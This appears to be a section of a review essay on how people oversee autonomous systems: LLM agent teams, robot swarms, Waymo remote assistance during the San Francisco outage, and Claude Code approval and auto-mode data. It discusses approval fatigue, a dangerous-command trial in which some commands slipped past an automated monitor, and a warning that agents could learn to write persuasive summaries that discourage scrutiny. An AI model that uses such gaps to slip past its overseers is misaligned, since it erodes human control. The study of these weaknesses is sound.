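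Wu and colleagues give the simulated user the facts and preferences it needs for the task, so it doesn't have to remember them or notice a problem on a crowded screen. Real operators make mistakes of attention, such as the mix-ups between collectives and sites in Roundtree and colleagues' experiment, and a few more mistaken overrides could change the results. On the research tasks, one more spoiled success would have cancelled the benefit of the unprompted message, though on the coding tasks it would have taken 13 more.

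The simulated user's personality can also affect results considerably. Wu and colleagues gave the user the same information but three different personalities for each type of task. GPT-4.1's success varied between personalities by 63 points on bargaining, 33 on research, 22 on coding and less than 7 on customer service. An estimate of how much people help with bargaining therefore depends heavily on which personality the researchers simulate.

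GPT-4.1 simulated the user, judged many of the results and was also one of the agents. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version gained the most from being able to ask the user. They may have been better at using help, or the user's writing may have been easier for them to interpret because it resembled their own. Wu and colleagues repeated some tasks with three other language models as the user, which checks whether the results depend on GPT-4.1 but not whether any of the models behaves like a person.

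### Editing the messages of a failed team

With several agents, someone who wants to correct a mistake has to work out which agent to correct. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, built a program that does this after a team has failed. They tested it mainly on Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator makes a plan and instructs other agents, such as one that browses the web and one that opens files. DoVer works in four steps:

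1. It splits the record of the run into attempts, each starting with a new plan.
2. A language model names the agent and the step that probably caused each attempt to fail.
3. It rewrites the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent at that point.
4. It restores the team to its state just before that step, inserts the new text and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

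Ma and colleagues preferred to test a diagnosis this way because people often can't agree on who was at fault. They reviewed 29 failed runs in which other researchers had marked the decisive error, and found the marked step doubtful in 14. In one run, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on something that didn't exist. The agent clicked on something unrelated and didn't report the problem, so both were partly to blame.

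| Type of task | Failed runs edited | Attempts edited | Replays that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 23 | 72 | 17.6% |
| GAIA (general assistance), mixed difficulty | 25 | 99 | 17.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 25 | 63 | 27.5% |
| GSMPlus (maths problems) | 141 | 198 | 49.0% |

A different team of agents worked on the maths problems. The percentages are shares of replays, so they don't show how many of the failed tasks DoVer rescued, because a task with four edited attempts counts four times as much as a task with one. DoVer found nothing to edit in some failed runs, including 73 of the 214 failures in maths.

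Intervening at the point of failure seems to matter. On the mixed GAIA tasks, Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that criticised the team's final answer and let the team try again, but neither corrected any of the 26 failures. By the end of a run, the record is often long and full of false leads, which makes it hard for the team to recover.

Several features of the test favor DoVer. Its prompts include the correct answer to the task, which an operator would rarely have. Some replays may also have succeeded by luck. In 12 of the 29 older runs that Ma and colleagues reviewed, a content filter or similar fault had interrupted the language model, and rerunning the task might have fixed that. DoVer also edits only runs that have already failed, so it can't turn a success into a failure. An operator watching a live team doesn't know how the run will end and can make it worse, as the critic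 in Vasudev and colleagues' experiment often did.

Many edits still did not help, sometimes because the diagnosis was wrong. In one case, DoVer misdiagnosed the browsing agent as having failed to find a file and instructed it to open that file. The agent had already opened it, so following the instruction changed nothing.

More often, the agents couldn't carry out the new instruction. On AssistantBench, 67% of the edited attempts were inconclusive, mostly because the agents hadn't followed the edit well enough to test the diagnosis. The figure was 58% on the mixed GAIA tasks and 29% on the easiest ones. In one task, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article and look for a link to a research paper. The agent could scroll only one screen at a time, so it scrolled once and never reached the link.

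A human operator who typed the same instruction would have got the same result. After Ma and colleagues gave the browsing agent a command for scrolling to the bottom of a page and improved how it handled PDF files, DoVer's edits solved three tasks on which they had previously made no progress.

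## Field records from robot swarms and driverless fleets

Two sets of field records show what operators do when networks fail, batteries run down and vehicles get in one another's way. One comes from military exercises in which a single person commanded a robot swarm, and the other from driverless fleets, whose remote staff answer requests from thousands of cars. Both are better evidence of how often operators act and how busy they are than of whether they help, because neither includes a comparison without operators.

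### One commander and a hundred robots

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), in which two teams built swarms of small drones and ground robots and deployed them at army training sites that resemble towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied one team's operators, known as swarm commanders, at the final exercise in November 2021.

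The commander worked in a building with no view of the swarm, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the robots as symbols on a three-dimensional model of the site. The robots searched for printed tags that stood for clues, bystanders, explosives and hostile fighters, and then had to find and secure a high-value target. A robot that came too close to a hostile tag could be put out of the mission until a medic revived it.

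The team wrote a mission plan in advance, and the commander started each part with a signal. The commander could also give new orders, called tactics, such as "surveil this building". Software could then choose suitable robots nearby, which planned their own routes.

The "100 robots" of the title included simulated ones. On 16 November, for example, the team began with 91 real vehicles and later added 30 simulated ones, after which the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. Fewer were active at any one time because drones had to return every 10 to 20 minutes for new batteries and hostile tags disabled many robots.

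The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and managed the network, and a team member sometimes told the commander which tactics to issue. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how the other OFFSET team explicitly divided the job between a commander who made the plans and an operator who sent the commands, supported by three further roles. So the exercises show that one person can send the commands for a very large swarm, but not that one person can run it alone.

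### Why the commander stepped in

Starting the mission plan isn't an intervention, because it only sets the swarm to work. The commander's later commands had several purposes:

- **Following up a discovery.** If the robots found a clue to the target's location, the commander could send a group there. This is a redirection.
- **Freeing stuck robots.** Launching many vehicles at once caused congestion. The robots tried to find a way out by themselves, but the commander could order a "nudge", which moved a robot a short distance so that it could plan a new route.
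- **Stopping or recalling robots.** These commands could override what a robot was doing. In high winds on 17 November, one type of drone began falling out of the sky, and the commander tried to recall all of that type.

Commanders normally waited for stuck robots to free themselves, but on 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander stepped in earlier to get the swarm moving. Later in the visit, the commander ordered out larger groups of vehicles, which caused more congestion. Intervention can therefore cause some of the problems that seem to justify it. The early commands also show that operators can intervene more often because of who is watching, even if the swarm is performing no worse.

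Commands took much more effort when the commander had to pick individual robots. During some shifts, the software assigned real and simulated vehicles to the same task, so the commander had to select only simulated ones to avoid launching real drones near the safety crew. One commander described being "stuck in the mud" whenever they couldn't trust the automatic selection.

Network delays made matters worse. The same commander recalled "flying blind" while giving orders from a display that was at least half a minute out of date.

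Adams and colleagues chart the commands minute by minute for three shifts, but they don't report an overall intervention rate, separate overrides from redirections, or compare missions with and without the commander's extra commands. They write that the commanders completed their missions successfully, but the missions, weather and number of working robots changed between shifts, so we can't tell from the results what the commands contributed. The team could have obtained at least a rough baseline by running the same mission plans in their simulator with and without the extra commands.

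### How often the commander was overloaded

Adams and colleagues estimated workload from body sensors. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise in the room. Neural networks turned these readings into estimates of mental, physical, speech and hearing workload, and the researchers combined them into an overall score every five seconds:

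$$W=100\cdot\frac{\text{measured workload}+\text{assumed workload}}{70.4}$$

Overall workload peaked at 70.4 in an earlier model of a person supervising a single drone. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

Of the 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range and none were in the underload range. (The paper's figure is 3.2%, apparently from dividing by the number of normal scores instead of all scores.) At five seconds per score, that's about 31 minutes of overload in 17 hours.

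Overload was more common at stressful times. While the visitors watched on 16 November, 16.2% of scores were in the overload range, compared with 4.7% for the rest of the shift. The longest continuous period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, when the commander was trying to send commands to 30 simulated vehicles through a failing system.

The size of the swarm doesn't explain the pattern, as these four shifts show:

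| Shift | Vehicles available | Scores in overload | Commander's own workload rating, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | 80 simulated | 0.9% | 28 |
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% | 22 |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% | 44 |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% | 38 |

On 11 November, the same commander worked both shifts and had far more overload with 26 vehicles than with 80. On 18 November, two commanders shared the largest swarm, but the sensors measured only one of them.

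The 15:00 shift on 11 November is also a reason to be cautious about the scores. It had the highest share of overload in the study, but the commander gave it the lowest workload rating. Either the commander misjudged the effort or the sensors picked up something other than workload.

The sensor data had gaps. The headset couldn't track eye movements, so the researchers used a fixed average for visual workload. The score therefore couldn't rise when the commander had too much to look at, even though the job is largely visual. Speech data were missing for several shifts. The noise meter kept failing, and even on the five shifts when it worked for a time, the researchers replaced about 78% of its readings with random values drawn around the average.

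The physical part of the score was also sometimes too high, because stress raises heart rate and breathing even when the commander is barely moving. The true share of time in overload could be higher or lower than 3%.

Both commanders had also helped develop the system and used its interface for hours every week. The gap between novices and experts in Kolling and colleagues' simulated searches suggests that a new operator might have found the same swarm much harder to manage.

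### Remote staff for driverless cars

Cars in a driverless taxi fleet share operators, but each car usually chooses its own manoeuvres, without recruitment, votes or a quorum. Such fleets can still show what happens when many autonomous machines depend on a few people.

Waymo has published the clearest staffing figures. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Each week, the cars drove more than four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides.

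A car that needs help sends a request, the system passes it to an available agent with the right training, and the agent then returns to the pool. The ratio of 43 cars per agent therefore doesn't measure fan-out, because no agent supervises a particular set of cars and some cars are parked at any given moment.

The published figures do give an upper limit on how much help the cars get. With 70 people on duty at all times, staff work 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride and one hour per 340 miles. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles per hour, staff time is about 4% of driving time. The share spent giving advice must be smaller, since these hours include waiting and other duties, such as responding to collisions.

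This limit is a poor guide to how often cars request help. If each request takes ten seconds, the staffing figures are consistent with agents answering about five requests per ride, which would keep them busy half the time, or one request for every two rides, which would keep them busy 5% of the time.

### The missing request rate

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their remote staff help the vehicles. All seven refused to say, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that such figures aren't comparable between companies and could mislead.

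That objection has some merit, since companies may count requests differently, but it's a reason to publish the definition along with the number.

Waymo told the senator that requests per mile have fallen over time and that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent answers. A count of requests would therefore greatly overstate how often people influence the driving. This resembles how the language-model agents corrected about half of their own errors, though Waymo doesn't say how many of its cars' solutions were good.

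The driverless-taxi company Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026. This suggests that the cars got better at passing obstacles, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common.

Waymo says the average time between a request for advice and the reply is "a matter of seconds". The companies gave more precise figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and operator. Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for its centres abroad. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, and Nuro reported 200. Motional's signals took 300 milliseconds to reach the operator and 80 to return.

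Latency matters if a car is moving and the operator's view is out of date. But it doesn't include the time a request waits for a free operator or the time the operator needs to understand the scene. A latency of a quarter of a second is a small part of an interaction that takes several seconds, and it is trivial if the car waits minutes for an operator.

Fleet companies have published even less about workload. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, and May Mobility's remote staff get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, but neither company has released a measure of how demanding the work is.

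### Advice the car can reject

Many of these interactions aren't overrides. A Waymo agent may only be checking whether a passenger has left the car or whether the cabin is clean. A Motional agent may approve the route the car has proposed or suggest a different one, which could reverse the car's choice. Even then, the car checks whether the suggestion is safe and can reject it.

Tesla gives its staff more control than Waymo does, letting them drive a stuck car directly at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but the company said in February that staff had never used it outside training.

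The ability to reject advice protects passengers only if the software recognises that the advice is bad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. This single case shows that remote advice can do harm, but not how often it does.

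Another weakness of waiting for requests is that a car sends none when it misreads a scene with high confidence, like the drone that mistook an object for a person. Waymo's agents don't watch the cars for mistakes, so there may be nobody who could notice the error.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But the cars sometimes also sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go.

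Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The requests formed a backlog, and the delayed replies added to congestion on already crowded streets.

City officials later supplied figures that Waymo's account had left out. The county transportation authority reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times (SFCTA, 2026). At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation, found cars in their way.

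The figure of 1,500 may count some cars more than once. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes it as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes each. Repeated stops by the same cars seem more likely than 1,500 different cars stopping, since Waymo's whole fleet had about 3,000 cars in six cities two months later. Some of the stoppages may also have been ordinary traffic jams.

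The overload spread to the telephone line that emergency crews use to get cars moved. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

### Why a shared pool fails all at once

A small pool of staff can serve a large fleet because cars usually need help at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 cars each need an agent 1% of the time. On average, ten agents are busy. If the requests are independent, more than 20 cars need help at once only about 0.2% of the time, so with 20 agents, cars rarely have to wait.

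Now suppose a power cut triples the need for help in every car at the same moment. Thirty requests arrive each minute, but the 20 agents can answer only 20. The queue grows by about ten cars a minute:

$$\text{queue after } t \text{ minutes}\approx(30-20)\,t$$

After ten minutes, about 100 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about five minutes to reach an agent. If demand then returns to normal, the queue shrinks by ten requests a minute and takes another ten minutes to clear. The pool falls behind because the requests are no longer independent, even though the agents are no slower than before and each request is just as easy.

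Real traffic can make the queue grow faster, because a car that stops at a junction may block others, which may then need help too. In a post for Stanford CIS, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that agents might have to free them in a particular order. Doing so is difficult if the system presents each car as a separate problem. A fan-out estimate based on waiting times from an ordinary day would therefore be far too high for a power cut.

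Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The two causes are hard to separate here, because the software controlled when the cars sent confirmation requests and the company decided how many people were available to answer them.

Waymo eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over and park. Redirecting the whole fleet avoided the need to decide thousands of crossings one by one. Fleet-wide commands suit problems that affect every car in the same way.

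Waymo has since changed its software so that staff can alert the fleet to a regional power cut. Cars can then cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without an agent's approval, which removes the queue of requests. Waymo says it had introduced the approvals out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

The new software also removes a human check. Waymo hasn't published how often its agents said no, so the public record doesn't show how useful that check was. If agents almost always told the cars to go, the confirmations mainly caused delay, but if they sometimes stopped a car from driving into danger, the software has to recognise those cases by itself.

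## Usage records from people supervising AI agents

Waymo hasn't published how often its remote staff rejected what a car proposed, but Anthropic has published comparable figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. They come mostly from ordinary work, with a person supervising an agent as it writes or runs software. Most cover one person with one agent. The main exception is a report on Anthropic's own staff, who often manage several agents at once.

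### How Anthropic gathered the data

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which The Greek Courier reprinted, drew on two sources. The first was the service other companies use to build Claude into their products. The researchers took about a million tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) from this service, but couldn't link them into sessions. The second source was Claude Code, where they could follow a session from start to finish.

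For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data themselves, so they had Claude classify details such as how complex each task was and why a user had interrupted. When they checked its classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved in an action, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

At the time, Claude Code mostly ran as a single thread of conversation. It could also start subagents to work in parallel, but the study doesn't report those sessions separately.

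### More automatic approval and more interruptions

At the time, Claude Code asked permission before acting by default. Users who turned on full automatic approval moved from in the loop to on the loop.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic attributes both increases to a single change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that both groups rarely interrupt, since even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns.

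Learning may explain less of the change than it seems to. The 40% figure describes people who had reached about 750 sessions, and the sample included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February, a user needed about five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from casual ones from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Longer turns would also raise the rate.

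Many interruptions weren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), a category that mixes overrides with redirections. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% when the user changed the requirements. In 14% of cases, users had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

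In other companies' products, people were also less involved in complex work. Claude labeled 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none.

### When the agent stops to ask

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to the study's summary. The body of the study instead reports that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

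The most common reason for a stop was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21%). Only 11% of stops were to request approval or confirmation.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. The counts don't measure how often a question prevented a mistake. An agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask, and driverless fleets have the same problem when they wait for cars to request help.

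### Fewer interventions and better results

Anthropic also looked at its own employees' use of Claude Code between August and December 2025. The average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

The better results more likely came from improvements in the agent than from people leaving it alone. Suppose an agent makes nine mistakes per session and its user corrects 60% of them, which gives 5.4 interventions. If a better model makes 5.5 mistakes and the user still corrects 60%, interventions fall to 3.3. More tasks succeed because the agent makes fewer mistakes, while the user is as willing to step in as before. If the same user had intervened less with the old agent, the results might well have been worse.

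Anthropic released new models in those months, and its staff had time to learn which tasks to delegate and how to word them. The tasks may also have changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, in a larger sample of Claude Code sessions, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. But the work didn't necessarily get easier. An earlier internal study, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, found that human turns per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1 between February and August 2025, while average task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5.

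The two internal figures don't seem to describe the same sessions, since the doubling applies only to the hardest tasks, while the fall in interventions apparently applies to all tasks. Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded.

It isn't clear what Anthropic counted as an intervention. A typical session in the larger sample had about four turns, so if users interrupted 9% of turns, there would be about 0.36 interruptions per session, roughly a ninth of the 3.3 interventions reported for staff. Either staff ran much longer sessions, or their count included more than interruptions, perhaps every follow-up message.

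### Steering by people who know the subject

The larger sample covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. The operators in the OPS-USERS experiments had a similar role, choosing where to search while the planner assigned the vehicles.

Agents took more actions per prompt for users who knew the subject, about 12 for experts and about five for novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' and 4% of novices' ended in a success that the researchers could verify, for example from passing tests. Novices gave up on 19% of their troubled sessions, while everyone else gave up on 5% to 7%.

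This suggests that the quality of instructions matters more than their number, but the measurement is partly circular. Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcripts it used to judge success, and it based the rating partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so a user whose corrections worked would tend to be rated an expert.

### Approving 97% of requests

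In August 2026, Anthropic stopped making human approval the default for most Claude Code subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user for approval again.

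Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as a reason for introducing the mode. Users had been approving 97% of permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%, but the two figures may not cover the same users or kinds of request.

A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review, because if 97% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Users rejected far more of the plans that Claude proposed, 39%, which is close to the 30% of schedules that operators changed in OPS-USERS. People may look harder at a plan than at a single command, or plans may need changing more often.

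Many users had already stopped reviewing actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from a command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and according to Anthropic, most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

### Testing whether reviewers notice danger

To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check.

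| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports the totals and the two cells where the reviewers disagreed, and the other two cells can be found by subtraction. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

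Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but the announcement doesn't explain how the researchers decided when the command would appear. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to see it after many requests, part of the drop is due to differences between testers.

The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so mistakes had few consequences for them. Someone protecting a company's customer records might read more carefully. But people who know they're being evaluated usually try harder, and the commands were meant to be obvious. A real user's catch rate could be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to match the automated check.

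The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic itself recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

The trial leaves out how often the automated check blocks safe commands, which is $f$ in the break-even formula. Data from the payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, give a rough idea: about 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. If each of those sessions had one block, and sessions ran to about 40 actions (four turns of ten), the check stopped about one action in 400. False alarms must be rarer than that, unless blocks cluster in a few sessions.

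### Comparing real sessions

The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, with six seriously harmful ones in each group. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both kinds were equally dangerous. These numbers are invented, but ruling out a similar case requires knowing how many sessions of each kind the systems flagged. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

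The same problem affects the claim that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more batches of code for review, because keen users may have adopted it first. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Much of that increase presumably comes from removing the permission requests, which were themselves interruptions, so it doesn't measure how much the work improved.

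### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues think that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the way current agents are designed makes their supervisors worse at supervising. Approval fatigue is one part of their argument.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each action is safe, and that the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people cope by taking shortcuts. In research the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

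Over time, users also lose practice at the tasks they delegate, which is again Bainbridge's irony of automation. Beginners may never learn the skills. Anthropic raised the same worry about its own engineers in an earlier internal study.

If developers train agents by treating approvals as evidence of good work, a tired user's quick approval rewards the agent for whatever made the plan easy to accept. Future agents could then learn to write confident, simplified summaries that discourage users from looking closely.

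The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's trial fits the first step well, at least within a single session. Evidence for lasting loss of skill comes largely from other uses of AI and from older automation. Mitchell and colleagues cite one study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they call this evidence initial, and writing essays is quite different from supervising an agent. They present the training loop as a risk and cite related findings that people prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them.

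Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a longer plan. They also argue that better explanations would not solve the problem, because people rarely study explanations closely and may trust a system more because it offers one, even if it is wrong.

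Their remedies include having users write down their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions for review, requiring breaks, and having people regularly do the task without AI. They also suggest planting errors to see whether the supervisor catches them, as Anthropic essentially did in its trial.

Planted errors would help in interpreting intervention rates. Mitchell and colleagues regard a falling rate of disagreement with an agent as a possible sign that its supervisor is giving in. The drop from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions at Anthropic could therefore be a warning, although the higher success rate makes it more likely that the agent improved. If staff still caught planted errors as often as before, the drop would mean they had less to correct. A drawback of such tests is that an employer could use the results to monitor staff.

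### Stepping in selectively

In its February study, Anthropic offers a different answer to approval fatigue. It argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" rather than approving every action, and it advises governments against requiring approval for each step.

Asking people to approve each action worked badly in the trial. In the runs Duan and colleagues recorded, agents later corrected 725 of their 1,403 errors without help, so stepping in at every error would often have been unnecessary. Experienced users also interrupted agents more often, which suggests they were still watching after they stopped approving each action.

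A person who interrupts 9% of turns isn't necessarily interrupting the right ones. The trial measured only how well people review requests, and nobody planted errors for users who were watching an agent run by itself. Those users might catch more errors because constant requests don't wear them out, or fewer because nothing prompts them to check. Software is also unusually favourable for supervision, as Anthropic's February study acknowledges, because people can test code before releasing it. In a field where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, selective supervision could miss much more.

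Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement rather than have them approve every step. They differ in expecting that attention to weaken unless companies protect it through training, rest and practice. Anthropic's recommendations put more weight on giving users a clear view of what the agent is doing and a simple way to redirect it.

### Time spent managing several agents

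Anthropic's October 2026 report on its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, is the most directly relevant record on supervising a group of agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, interactive agents logged six times as many hours as employees, and they describe human attention as the bottleneck.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that managing agents, or "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) gives the same 22% as a share of employees' time, which would be a much bigger claim. A share of sessions doesn't convert into hours, because sessions vary in length and people also work outside them. Meta-work also includes tasks other than intervention, such as writing instructions for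 agents and building tools to monitor them.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. If the six-to-one ratio includes that waiting, agents worked only about 1.2 hours for each hour of human work. The ratio would then be weak evidence of fan-out, because opening another session is easier than giving it attention. Waiting also matters less here than in a driverless fleet, where a stopped car can block an ambulance. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) notes that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business.

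Nobody at the company could check everything. Hochstein lists the report's estimates of how long each employee would need to read a week's output from their agents, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent 40 hours reading would get through about 9% of the text. Much of it may not need reading, but someone has to decide which parts to read.

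Anthropic isn't a typical workplace, since it makes the agents and encourages staff to use them heavily. Bot Mutiny relays outside researchers' doubts about the motives behind the report, which comes as the company is expected to go public soon. Many of the agents in the report do separate jobs for the same person, and they don't form a collective like a swarm. Supervising them therefore resembles supervising a driverless fleet, where unrelated requests compete for the attention of a few people.

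The agents are also bad at showing which requests are urgent. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed when they need help opening a juice box as when they have a bleeding finger. Some staff have responded by building an agent that sorts the other agents' requests. That could spare them many interruptions, much as Swamy and colleagues' software did by choosing which robot an operator should help. But a person may never see a request that the sorting agent wrongly ranks as trivial, unless someone regularly checks a sample of those it set aside.
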